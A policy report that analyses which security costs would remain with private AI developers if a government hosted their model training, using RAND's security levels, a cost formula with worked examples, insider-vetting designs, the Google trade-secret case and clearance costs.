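# Security costs that stay with AI developers when the government hosts their training

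## What would a government training facility protect, and what would stay outside it?

State-hosted training means training a private developer's AI model in a computing facility that a government guards and either owns or runs. In the United States it is still a proposal. By one estimate, a site able to withstand foreign intelligence services would cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than a small developer could afford. If the state paid for it, large developers might lose an economy of scale, the advantage of spreading that cost over a bigger business. Whether they would lose it depends on the security costs that stay with each firm. In this report, a tenant is a developer that trains in the state's facility, and a residual security cost is any security cost the tenant still bears after moving in.

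### Why a state would steal a model

The main thing to protect is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, explains that stealing the weights is attractive because it avoids most of the expense of developing a model. Reproducing a leading model legitimately takes chips, data and know-how, and reported training costs had by then reached $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only a description of the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights themselves, and enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words.

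The thief also escapes the developer's usage limits and monitoring. Governments have a strategic motive as well. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a successful theft could wipe out years of technological lead. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* says the US lead in computing power makes unreleased weights especially valuable to a country that is short of it, and cites FBI warnings that China and other states are targeting American AI firms. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one tool among many for acquiring American technology, alongside methods like buying compiled data from vendors.

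The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing incidents at Meta and the French developer Mistral. The small number of public cases offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

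### The five security levels

RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts to sort attackers into five classes by skill and resources. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection a system needs against the matching class. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that RAND adds at this level |
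| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
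| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND's wording for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels; RAND asks only that one could plausibly claim such a system would thwart most of these attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as roughly equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach, but this draft standard, from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers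 from leading AI companies, is meant to make it available to those companies by 2028 or 2029.

RAND based its upper security levels on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They agreed much more about SL1 and SL2.

A government facility cannot reach one of RAND's security levels by itself, because the levels also cover the rest of the developer's company. RAND's lists include office security and careful disposal of printed paper at SL2, vetting of investors at SL4, and personal protection for executives at SL5. A developer could therefore train its model in a hall built to SL5 while the rest of the company remained at SL2. RAND adds that spending more on defense against one kind of attack, such as hacking, does not make up for weak defenses against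 another, such as bribery.

### Nevo's plan for a state facility

The fullest proposal for a state facility is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) by Sella Nevo, the first-named author of the RAND study. Nevo argues that the market will not supply this level of security, because a developer bears only a fraction of the harm that theft or sabotage would do to the country, and because a developer that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't.

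Nevo's plan for facilities has three steps. First, the Departments of Defense and Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI testing body, would carry out a feasibility study. It would examine whether existing government and commercial sites could be refitted, what construction would require, what legal powers apply, and how the facility could be run.

Next, Defense or Energy would fund or build small pilots. These would run trained models but not do pretraining, the long and very large first stage of training. They would test security technology, train personnel and host work for government clients. They would also hold, in an emergency, a model found after training to be critical to secure.

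Full-scale construction would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only vetted people needed to run the facility could enter.

The case for building a new facility rests on Nevo's 2025 statement that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier models (the most capable of their time) and defend them against top-priority operations by highly capable states. Locking model weights in an offline vault is much easier than protecting them while thousands of chips compute with them and engineers submit code and read results. Evidence from early 2026 supports his statement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and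 Thiergart and colleagues found that current AI chips fall short of what SL5 requires. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against.

Nevo leaves open much of what matters to a small developer, including the rent and who would be admitted. He says agencies could use the new security tools on models they receive from companies, or industry could use the tools directly. Hosting small private developers is a possible use of such a site, but it goes somewhat beyond what he describes. He also proposes government services that extend outside the facility, such as test attacks and threat intelligence.

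The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that also published Nevo's essay, proposed a different bargain in early 2025. In its "Special Compute Zones", the government would help finance power plants and speed up permits for computing clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, leading AI and computing firms would commit to invest in security good enough to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Federal agencies would advise on design, test the defences and help screen staff, but the firms would still build and pay for the protection, which is the most expensive part of security. Large developers would therefore keep any advantage their size gives them.

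### What federal sites offered by late 2026

Actual federal projects look more like IFP's bargain than Nevo's, though they include less on security. The largest announced in the summer of 2026 is at Paducah, Kentucky, on the grounds of a government-owned uranium enrichment plant that shut down in 2013. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data centre campus there, and the energy company NextEra will build and own the power supply. Private investors are putting up more than $100 billion, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031. Its announcement names no AI developer as a user and offers no federal protection for models. The federal government mainly contributes the site, with its existing power lines, water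 and fibre connections.

Similar projects are under way elsewhere. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions one at Portsmouth, Ohio, and a list of 16 federal sites to which the department could invite technology companies. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the department's nuclear security agency chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data centre with 2 gigawatts of its own power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). A lease alone would not mean that the agency protects the data centre. Not every site is going ahead. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*, reported in August 2026 that the department was not accepting the private proposals it had solicited for Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

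The national laboratories come closer to state-run security. CSIS notes that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, but the laboratory uses them for the government's own national security research. Congress also gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to create AI models with industry, a small fraction of the tens of billions that Nevo's sites would cost.

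Private companies also sell highly secure computing. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AI cloud for intelligence and defence agencies. It sits in data centres accredited as SCIFs, the American term for workspaces built and guarded to government rules for secret material. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon has launched a cloud for companies' classified work. Neither launch was about hosting a developer's training runs.

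The *2025 AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's AI strategy, recommends improving the financial market for computing power so that startups don't have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. That would lower the cost of computing, but securing it is a separate problem.

Judging by public announcements, no federal site yet appears to offer private developers state-run security for training, though a less publicised programme may exist. On 30 November 2026, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urged the federal government to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision, which suggests that the decision is still largely private.

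### One model, from idea to customer

RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: research, training, internal use, public service, and use on another organisation's premises. If somebody built Nevo's facility and a small developer got a place in it, the facility would cover some of these settings much better than others.

A model begins as an idea in a researcher's head, which is then written down in messages, notes and code on office computers. The developer tests the idea on small models before paying for a large run. The facility protects none of this unless these experiments also move onto the government's machines. RAND's benchmarks also cover little of this work, since they leave out research on small models. The design by Thiergart and colleagues includes research experiments and remote offices in a wider secure network that is cut off from the internet.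 An office in San Francisco that connects to this network would have to meet the same requirements as the data centre.

The facility covers training better than any other step. The weights are created inside the guarded site, and the state pays for the perimeter, the guards and the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues would confine the work to a weight enclave, an isolated part of the secure network where systems may access the weights directly and run only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature. But the tenant's employees still have to write that code, choose the data and fix the run when it fails. Under Nevo's entry rule, many of them would probably stay outside and work through a restricted connection, which limits what they can take out of the building but does less to stop a dishonest engineer from sabotaging the run.

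After training, the developer uses the model internally to write code and help with research. Thiergart and colleagues expect this use to become worth more than sales to customers as AI research becomes automated. If the facility also runs finished models, the weights can stay inside it. If it only trains them, the developer has to take the weights out and guard them itself. In both cases, the model's answers reach the developer's staff, and a rival who collects enough answers can train another model on them to copy the first one's abilities (distillation).

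The arrangement is hardest to maintain when the developer sells the model to the public. Running a model to answer users' requests, known as inference serving, normally requires a constant internet connection, and the network that Thiergart and colleagues designed for development, training and internal use has none. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, notes that training tends to run on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while serving spreads across rented chips, shared data centres and distant regions. Each site that runs the model needs a copy of all or part of the weights. A thief then has no reason to attack the government facility, because the same weights are easier to steal elsewhere. The government could also serve customers from its own site, but it would then be running a commercial cloud service as well as a training centre.

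The last step is giving partners access, and the training facility does not protect the model at this stage. A large customer may want to run the model on its own premises, and the security of the weights then depends on that customer's defences. Suppliers and outside testers may also need some access, and RAND lists vendors with access to information as one of the routes an attacker could use.

A strong facility could increase the risk to the steps it doesn't cover. CSIS argues that as laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to go after weaker points. It gives the example of the Chinese group Silk Typhoon, which used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach valuable data. CSIS infers this from attackers' incentives and does not measure how far they would shift, but the argument suggests that a tenant's remaining security costs might rise once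 the government has secured the training.

Five residual costs stay with the tenant:

- It has to vet and monitor its own staff, because the people who write the training code and use the model can betray it from outside the facility.
- The offices and computers where research happens need protection, since most of the work before and after a training run takes place there.
- Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, need guarding separately from the weights, because an engineer can carry many of them out in memory.
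- Serving customers means defending every site that holds a copy of the weights, and watching for users who are trying to copy the model through its answers.
- Every partner, supplier or outside tester with access to the model or the company's systems has to be checked, restricted and supervised.

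## When would state hosting end the cost advantage of large developers?

A tenant pays for a background check on every employee, so that cost grows with the firm. But it needs only one insider-threat team whether it employs 200 people or 5,000, which favours large firms because they spread the cost over more people. How much of the large developers' advantage survives state hosting depends mostly on the fixed costs that tenants still pay.

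### The cost formula

Suppose a developer has n employees and secures its own training site. Its yearly security bill is

C = F + f + vn

F is the cost of securing the training facility, f is the firm-level fixed cost (the residual costs that are about the same for small and large firms), and v is the residual cost per employee. If the state hosts training for free, a firm with n employees no longer pays F but still pays f + vn.

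Economists measure scale economies by dividing average cost by marginal cost, which is the cost of adding one more unit, here one employee. The average cost is (F + f)/n + v and the marginal cost is v, so the measure is

S = 1 + (F + f)/(vn)

A firm lowers its cost per head by growing if S is above 1, and size makes no difference if S equals 1. State hosting reduces S to 1 + f/(vn), which is above 1 for every firm unless f is zero. With costs of this form, hosting therefore ends the advantage of size only if none of the tenant's remaining costs are fixed.

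The draft SL5 standard gives good reason to think f is well above zero. Thiergart and colleagues would have each organisation run an insider-threat programme that coordinates information security, personnel security, legal staff, human resources and physical security. Each would also need a senior officer to accredit its secure workspaces and would have to invest in research on detecting malicious training data. A larger firm would need bigger versions of these, but a small firm can't do without them. Vetting and monitoring belong mostly in v, because their depth depends on what each person can access. Some rules fall between f and v. For example, two cleared people must be present at all times in areas where protected information is accessible, so even a firm with a handful of researchers needs a minimum number of cleared staff.

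### A worked example

The yearly figures in this example are assumptions: F is $2 billion, f is $50 million and v is $50,000. The small firm has 200 employees and the large one has 5,000.

| | Firm of 200 | Firm of 5,000 | Ratio | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total bill, own facility | $2.06 billion | $2.3 billion | | |
| Total bill, free state hosting | $60 million | $300 million | | |
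| Cost per head, own facility | $10.3 million | $0.46 million | 22 | $9.84 million |
| Cost per head, free state hosting | $0.3 million | $0.06 million | 5 | $0.24 million |

Both firms save $2 billion, which is $10 million per head for the small firm and $0.4 million for the large one. S falls from 206 to 6 for the small firm and from 9.2 to 1.2 for the large one. By then the large firm has nearly exhausted its scale economies, but the small firm could still greatly reduce its cost per head by growing.

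Both firms pay v for every employee, so v cancels out of the gap in cost per head, which equals the fixed costs multiplied by (1/200 − 1/5,000). Hosting therefore leaves a fraction f/(F + f) of the original gap, or 2.4%, and that fraction would be the same for any two firm sizes. The ratio after hosting depends instead on how f compares with v. If f were $10 million, the small firm would pay about 1.9 times as much per head as the large one, and if f were $200 million, nearly 12 times as much.

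The same row of the table can support the view that state hosting would let small developers compete or the view that it would leave them at a disadvantage. It removes almost 98% of the gap, but small developers still pay five times as much per head as large ones. Economists disagree similarly about what counts as a barrier to entry. Some count any cost that keeps newcomers out, while others count only costs that newcomers bear and established firms don't.

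The total cost of security matters more than the cost per head when a firm decides whether to enter the market. An investor in the 200-person firm has to find $60 million a year for security instead of $2.06 billion, and a rival's lower cost per head does little to change whether the investor can afford that. After entry, the remaining gap in cost per head can still hurt the small firm. If an average employee costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads (also a stipulated figure), security raises this to $800,000 at the small firm and $560,000 at the large one, so the small firm pays 43% more for the same labour. That would be a serious handicap in a business that spends most of its money on people, but a much smaller one in a business that spends most of it on chips.

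### What would SL4 or SL5 actually cost?

Published estimates are scarce, and they measure different things, so nobody can simply add them up.

The main estimate of the facility's cost is Nevo's tens of billions of dollars. Spreading $20 billion over ten years gives $2 billion a year, which is why F has that value above. But Nevo's figure covers the construction of whole sites, and an ordinary data centre would need much of the same construction. The extra cost of security alone could be well below $2 billion a year, although guards and other running costs would add to it. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, building security in at the outset is simpler and more cost-effective, so a developer that had to refit existing sites would probably face a higher F than one starting afresh.

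A site that only runs finished models would cost far less. IFP's 2026 recommendations cite RAND's estimate of $37–50 million for a small trial site and $277–345 million for a full-size one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes such sites as SL5 facilities that developers could build today with proven technology, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Training involves frequent changes to code, so these prices are a poor guide to F, though they may be a better guide to f. If the state facility only trained models and a tenant wanted a site of this kind to run its own models, the full-size version would add roughly $30 million a year over ten years, before operating costs, raising f in the example from $50 million to about $80 million.

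The best published evidence on v is in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. At $500,000 per employee, that is $25,000–50,000 for each person on the payroll. The $50,000 in the example is therefore at the top of the range for a standard that isn't meant to stop state attackers who single out the company, and SL5 would presumably cost more. The percentage also probably includes some fixed cost. In a firm of 200, it would mean 10 to 20 people, who would have to cover physical security, access controls, the software supply chain, monitoring and testing.

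*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies' safety and security, prices outside audits by the engagement. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that the lightest level would cost about $300,000–600,000, the next $1 million or more, and the most demanding levels several million dollars a year. A $3 million audit would cost the small firm $15,000 per head and the large one $600. The real difference would be somewhat smaller, since the price depends on the scope of the audit and a large firm has more to inspect.

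The only estimate of what SL5 would cost a whole company comes from Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the research group Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic. In a February 2024 talk, he said it might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but that this estimate was not well calibrated. The share seems unlikely to be a third for firms of every size, because Ladish had the leading companies in mind, and a third of a 200-person firm's budget would not normally buy a facility on the scale that Nevo describes. If the share were the same for every firm, large developers would have no cost advantage for the state to remove.

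None of these figures account for delay. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led work on the company's new policy, gives a personal account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of other goals that the effect would be similar. A finished state facility would spare tenants the wait for construction, though its rules might still slow their daily work.

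Karnofsky's account also casts doubt on the example's assumption that the large firm would otherwise pay F. At present, large developers have little reason to do so. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic now treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, because it might fall behind if it acted alone. If no developer is paying for state-proof security, hosting can't remove a cost advantage in providing it. Hosting would make models safer, but it could also raise a small developer's costs. If the facility admitted only tenants with strict vetting and secure offices, a firm that now spends $5 million a year on ordinary security might have to spend something like $60 million. The argument that hosting ends large developers' cost advantage is strongest if the government would otherwise require every frontier developer to reach SL5 at its own expense.

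### What if tenants pay fees?

A government that spends $2 billion a year on securing a facility may want some of it back from the users. The effect on small developers depends heavily on how it divides the bill. Suppose the two firms in the example are the only tenants and their fees cover all of F:

| Fee | Small firm's total bill | Large firm's total bill | Ratio per head | Gap per head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
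| None | $60 million | $300 million | 5 | $0.24 million |
| In proportion to staff | $137 million | $2.22 billion | 1.5 | $0.24 million |
| Equal shares | $1.06 billion | $1.3 billion | 20 | $5.04 million |

Equal fees bring back most of the small firm's original disadvantage. A fee proportional to staff acts like an increase in v, so it leaves the gap unchanged and brings the ratio close to 1, but it more than doubles the small firm's bill. By the ratio, the small firm looks better off paying this fee than using the facility for free, which is a good reason not to judge the policy by the ratio alone.

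A data centre would more likely charge for computing time. A small firm training small models would then pay little. If it trained a model as large as its rival's, it would need about as much computing and would pay close to an equal share, despite having one twenty-fifth of the staff. Fees based on use would be the greatest burden for small developers trying to compete at the frontier.

More tenants would lower the small firm's costs. With ten sharing the cost equally, it would pay a fee of $200 million and a total of $260 million, or $1.3 million per head. But large developers might not join. With fees proportional to staff, the large firm would save only $77 million a year compared with securing its own site, and it might prefer to keep control of its operations. If it stayed out, the small firm would have to cover the whole $2 billion or the government would have to subsidise the facility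 after all.

### What if costs don't rise in step with staff?

Insider risk is one reason to doubt the assumption, built into the term vn, that each additional employee costs the same to secure. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumed that about 0.5% of the employees with privileged access at the leading US company were leaking secrets to China, rising to 1% in 2026. He based the starting rate roughly on the share of spies among the most important Manhattan Project staff. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of being a leaker, a group of 200 has one leaker on average and a 63% chance of at least one. A group of 5,000 has 25 on average and is almost certain to have at least one. For the larger group to match the smaller group's odds, each member would have to be about 25 times less likely to leak, which would presumably require spending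 more per person.

A simple way to include this is to add a cost wn², which grows with the square of headcount, roughly as the number of possible pairs of colleagues does. A large firm's cost per head can then match a small firm's even though f is above zero. In the example, this happens when w is $50. Both firms would pay $310,000 per head, but the large firm's total bill after hosting would have to rise from $300 million to $1.55 billion. Dean's rates are assumptions for a scenario, and he applied them to a privileged group of about 1,000 to 2,000 people, not the whole payroll. They make it plausible that large firms pay more per person, but they are weak evidence for an increase that big.

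Costs could also rise more slowly than headcount. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said that most work at the labs wouldn't require direct read access to a full frontier model's weights, and that SL5 rules would affect only small groups working directly on such models. Suppose those groups number 100 people at the small firm and 500 at the large one, and each firm pays the per-person cost v only for them. The small firm then pays $55 million and the large one $75 million. Averaged over all staff, the small firm pays about 18 times as much per employee, compared with 5 times in the original example. The true cost per person in these groups would be higher than $50,000, which would lower the ratio.

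Nevo's point seems right for weights, which a firm can keep from most of its staff. It is less convincing for algorithmic insights, because researchers need to share ideas to do their work. A tenant probably gains more from size than the formula implies if it mainly wants to protect weights, but it may gain less if it also wants to keep its algorithmic insights secret.

### Security compared with the training bill

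A small developer also has to pay for training, which could affect its chances far more than security does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The next table adds a yearly training bill to the example, assuming both firms train equally expensive models.

| Training bill | Small firm's total, own facility | Small firm's total, free state hosting | Saving | Ratio per head, before and after |
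| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | $2.56 billion | $0.56 billion | 78% | 23, then 17.5 |
| $5 billion | $7.06 billion | $5.06 billion | 28% | 24.2, then 23.9 |

Training is a large fixed cost that free security does not reduce. If training costs $500 million, hosting makes entry much cheaper, but the large firm keeps most of its overall cost advantage per head. If training costs $5 billion, the small firm still needs more than $5 billion a year, and hosting barely changes the ratio between the two firms' costs per head. The small firm's remaining security costs are then only about 1% of its total spending, so cutting them further would hardly affect entry. To end the large firm's advantage, the state would also have to subsidise computing, which is a different and much more expensive policy.

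The think tank CNAS warned in an older projection that rising training costs may create an oligopoly at the frontier. It also projected that the cost of reaching a given level of capability would fall by a factor of roughly 1,000 within five years. A model that costs $5 billion to train today would then cost about $5 million, which a small firm could afford without help. By then, though, many others could train an equally capable model, and a foreign state would have much less reason to steal it. Free hosting would help small developers most in the years before that, when they can afford to train a model that is still worth protecting at SL5.

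## Who would vet and monitor the developer's own staff?

A government that guards a training site decides who may enter, but the developer still decides whom to hire, which engineers to trust with its code and when to dismiss them. Guards at the site can't stop an engineer elsewhere from sabotaging a run. They also can't stop an employee from revealing a method in conversation, a risk that RAND notes in a report on algorithmic insights. Nevo's IFP plan lists personnel security and facility security as separate needs.

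Some attackers try to get hired by the developer. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the filing that Anthropic made before its November 2026 stock market listing. Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. A tenant with 200 employees would face similar threats if its models were worth stealing, and would have to compete with these companies for the same specialists.

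### An insider programme, step by step

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues give a detailed design for such a programme. The firm first assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. It reviews the ratings every year and whenever a job changes significantly. The level determines how deeply the firm investigates the person in the job, what they must agree to, and how closely the firm monitors them.

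| Level | Screening | Obligations added at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality, acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, interviews with the person and with references | Two-person approval, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

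The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long background questionnaire that applicants for a US security clearance fill in. The firm checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. A new employee can get provisional access during these checks if the firm adds other safeguards.

Two-person approval limits what one dishonest employee can do. At least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. The firm can enforce two-person approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither holder can use it alone. Only SenL-5 staff may enter protected areas without an escort, and even SenL-4 staff need a custodian with them.

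Keeping two custodians in an area sets a minimum number of cleared staff. Doing so around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or about ten full-time people once holidays and sickness are included. Ten people are 5% of a firm of 200 and 0.2% of a firm of 5,000. An area that opens only in office hours would need perhaps three or four. The government could supply escorts inside its own facility, but the tenant would still need custodians for any protected office of its own.

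Monitoring ranges from occasional criminal record checks and account audits at the lowest levels to intensive monitoring of custodians' activity on the most restricted systems. Analysts also look at personnel records, because disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. If the warning signs are serious enough, the firm suspends the person's access. A small firm may notice a change in someone's behaviour sooner because its staff all know each other, but its analyst may have to investigate a friend or the founder.

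The firm rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months, or sooner if they move to a higher level or monitoring raises a concern. Even if everyone stayed at SenL-1, a firm of 200 would do about 133 rescreenings a year and a firm of 5,000 about 3,333. The US government has largely stopped reinvestigating its own staff at fixed intervals. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, it now relies on automated record checks that run continuously. Private firms have less access to official records, so they probably need the fixed schedule more.

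When someone leaves, the firm has to close their accounts and remind them of the agreements they signed. SenL-5 staff also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The period just before departure is also risky, as a case at Google shows.

### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large models. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train such models. He downloaded the files to his own computer that December, shortly before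 leaving Google.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cited his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote of helping China match the international level in computing infrastructure. But in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

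The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year in prison less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each count of theft carried a maximum of ten years in prison, so the sentence may do little to deter others.

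Screening before hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, because prosecutors dated the start of the thefts to three years after he joined, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. Rescreening might also have missed him. At 18-month intervals from May 2019, Google would have rescreened him in May 2022, the month the uploads began, and not again until November 2023, six months after they ended. At 13-month intervals, one check would have fallen in August 2022, in the middle of the uploads, but he could still have lied on the form. Monitoring large uploads to personal accounts had a better chance of catching him.

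Google is one of the largest AI developers, but its size did not prevent the theft. State hosting might not have prevented it either, because Ding stole material about the design of a training system, and a tenant's engineers would still need the training software on their own machines to work on it.

### Government investigation or private vetting?

A later text of the standard, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, describes two ways to vet the people with the most sensitive access. In a formal partnership, government agencies would use their existing powers to investigate the firm's staff and decide whom to trust. The task force considers this the strongest option, but it may require a new law. The alternative is the Sensitivity Levels, which a firm can run by itself. Both are still under development.

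A private investigator can verify a degree or interview a former manager, but can't ask an intelligence agency what it knows about a candidate's contacts. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether it can be good enough for SL5. State hosting would probably make the partnership more likely, since the government would want to investigate anyone who enters its facility. It would have less reason to investigate the developer's other staff.

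The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, but the memorandum doesn't guarantee this help to any particular firm, and all of it depends on available funds.

State law also complicates private vetting. The standard's list of *Open Questions* includes whether firms can monitor staff closely enough under the privacy laws of California and Illinois. California's laws matter most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a Californian employer that commissions an outside background investigation must tell the candidate its nature and scope, get written consent and let the candidate request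 a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. If the government did the check, it could keep the sensitive findings to itself and give the employer only a recommendation.

### What does a clearance cost, and who can get one?

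The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the US government's background investigations. For the year from October 2026, DCSA (2025) charges federal agencies $455 for a Secret clearance investigation and $5,890 for a Top Secret one. The Pentagon pays more because its price includes adjudication, the decision whether to trust the person. Continuous vetting afterwards costs $83 to $95 per person a year. The latest waiting times in the table are for employees of Defense Department contractors and come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances.

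| | Secret | Top Secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation, other agencies | $455 | $5,890 |
| Investigation and adjudication, Pentagon | $735 | $6,240 |
| Average total wait | 197 days | 243 days |
| Part of the wait spent on adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |

ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave shorter waits than these in March, at 156 and 227 days. Those figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases, so the difference doesn't show that the process has slowed down.

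Waiting for a clearance can cost far more than the investigation itself. If an employee costs $500,000 a year, as in the worked example, and is half as useful until the clearance arrives, a 243-day wait wastes about $166,000, which is 28 times the price of a Top Secret investigation.

The government eases this problem for its own workers by letting about 80% of them start work after a preliminary decision, according to incomplete data collected by the Performance Accountability Council. A tenant could do the same for less sensitive jobs, but it would be much riskier for weight custodians, who could copy or sabotage a model before their vetting was finished.

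Investigative capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle. DCSA had more than 152,000 pending investigations in the spring quarter of 2026, up from 98,000 in January. A developer with 5,000 employees would add about 3% to that backlog if it submitted them all at once, and a developer with 200 would hardly affect it.

A developer can't simply buy a clearance. DCSA takes orders for background investigations from government bodies, under agreements between agencies. According to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide from a company that serves federal contractors, individuals can't apply on their own and need a federal agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them. A small firm that builds commercial models and does no classified work would therefore have no obvious route to clearances, even if it offered to pay. Large developers that already do classified work have a sponsor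 for at least some staff.

When a contractor does have a sponsor, the investigation fee is probably not its main expense. *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, a post on a recruiting site's blog, says the contractor doesn't pay the fee. *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, on the same blog, counts the fee among the company's costs, along with the wait, continuous vetting and the fixed overhead of being a cleared facility. DCSA's billing rules fit the first post better. In both accounts, the contractor bears the overhead.

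Hosting could solve the sponsorship problem if the government treated tenancy as a reason to sponsor the tenant's staff for clearances. It might give each tenant a classified contract, or Congress might create a separate kind of clearance for AI work. Without either, a small tenant would have to rely on private vetting for anyone the facility's operators did not check.

### Foreign researchers

Clearances normally go only to US citizens, which is a serious problem for AI developers. Just Security cites an estimate that in July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of these people are citizens, so the share who couldn't get a clearance is lower, but probably still large. The standard doesn't yet specify how a firm should screen non-citizens, or staff in foreign offices, to an equivalent level.

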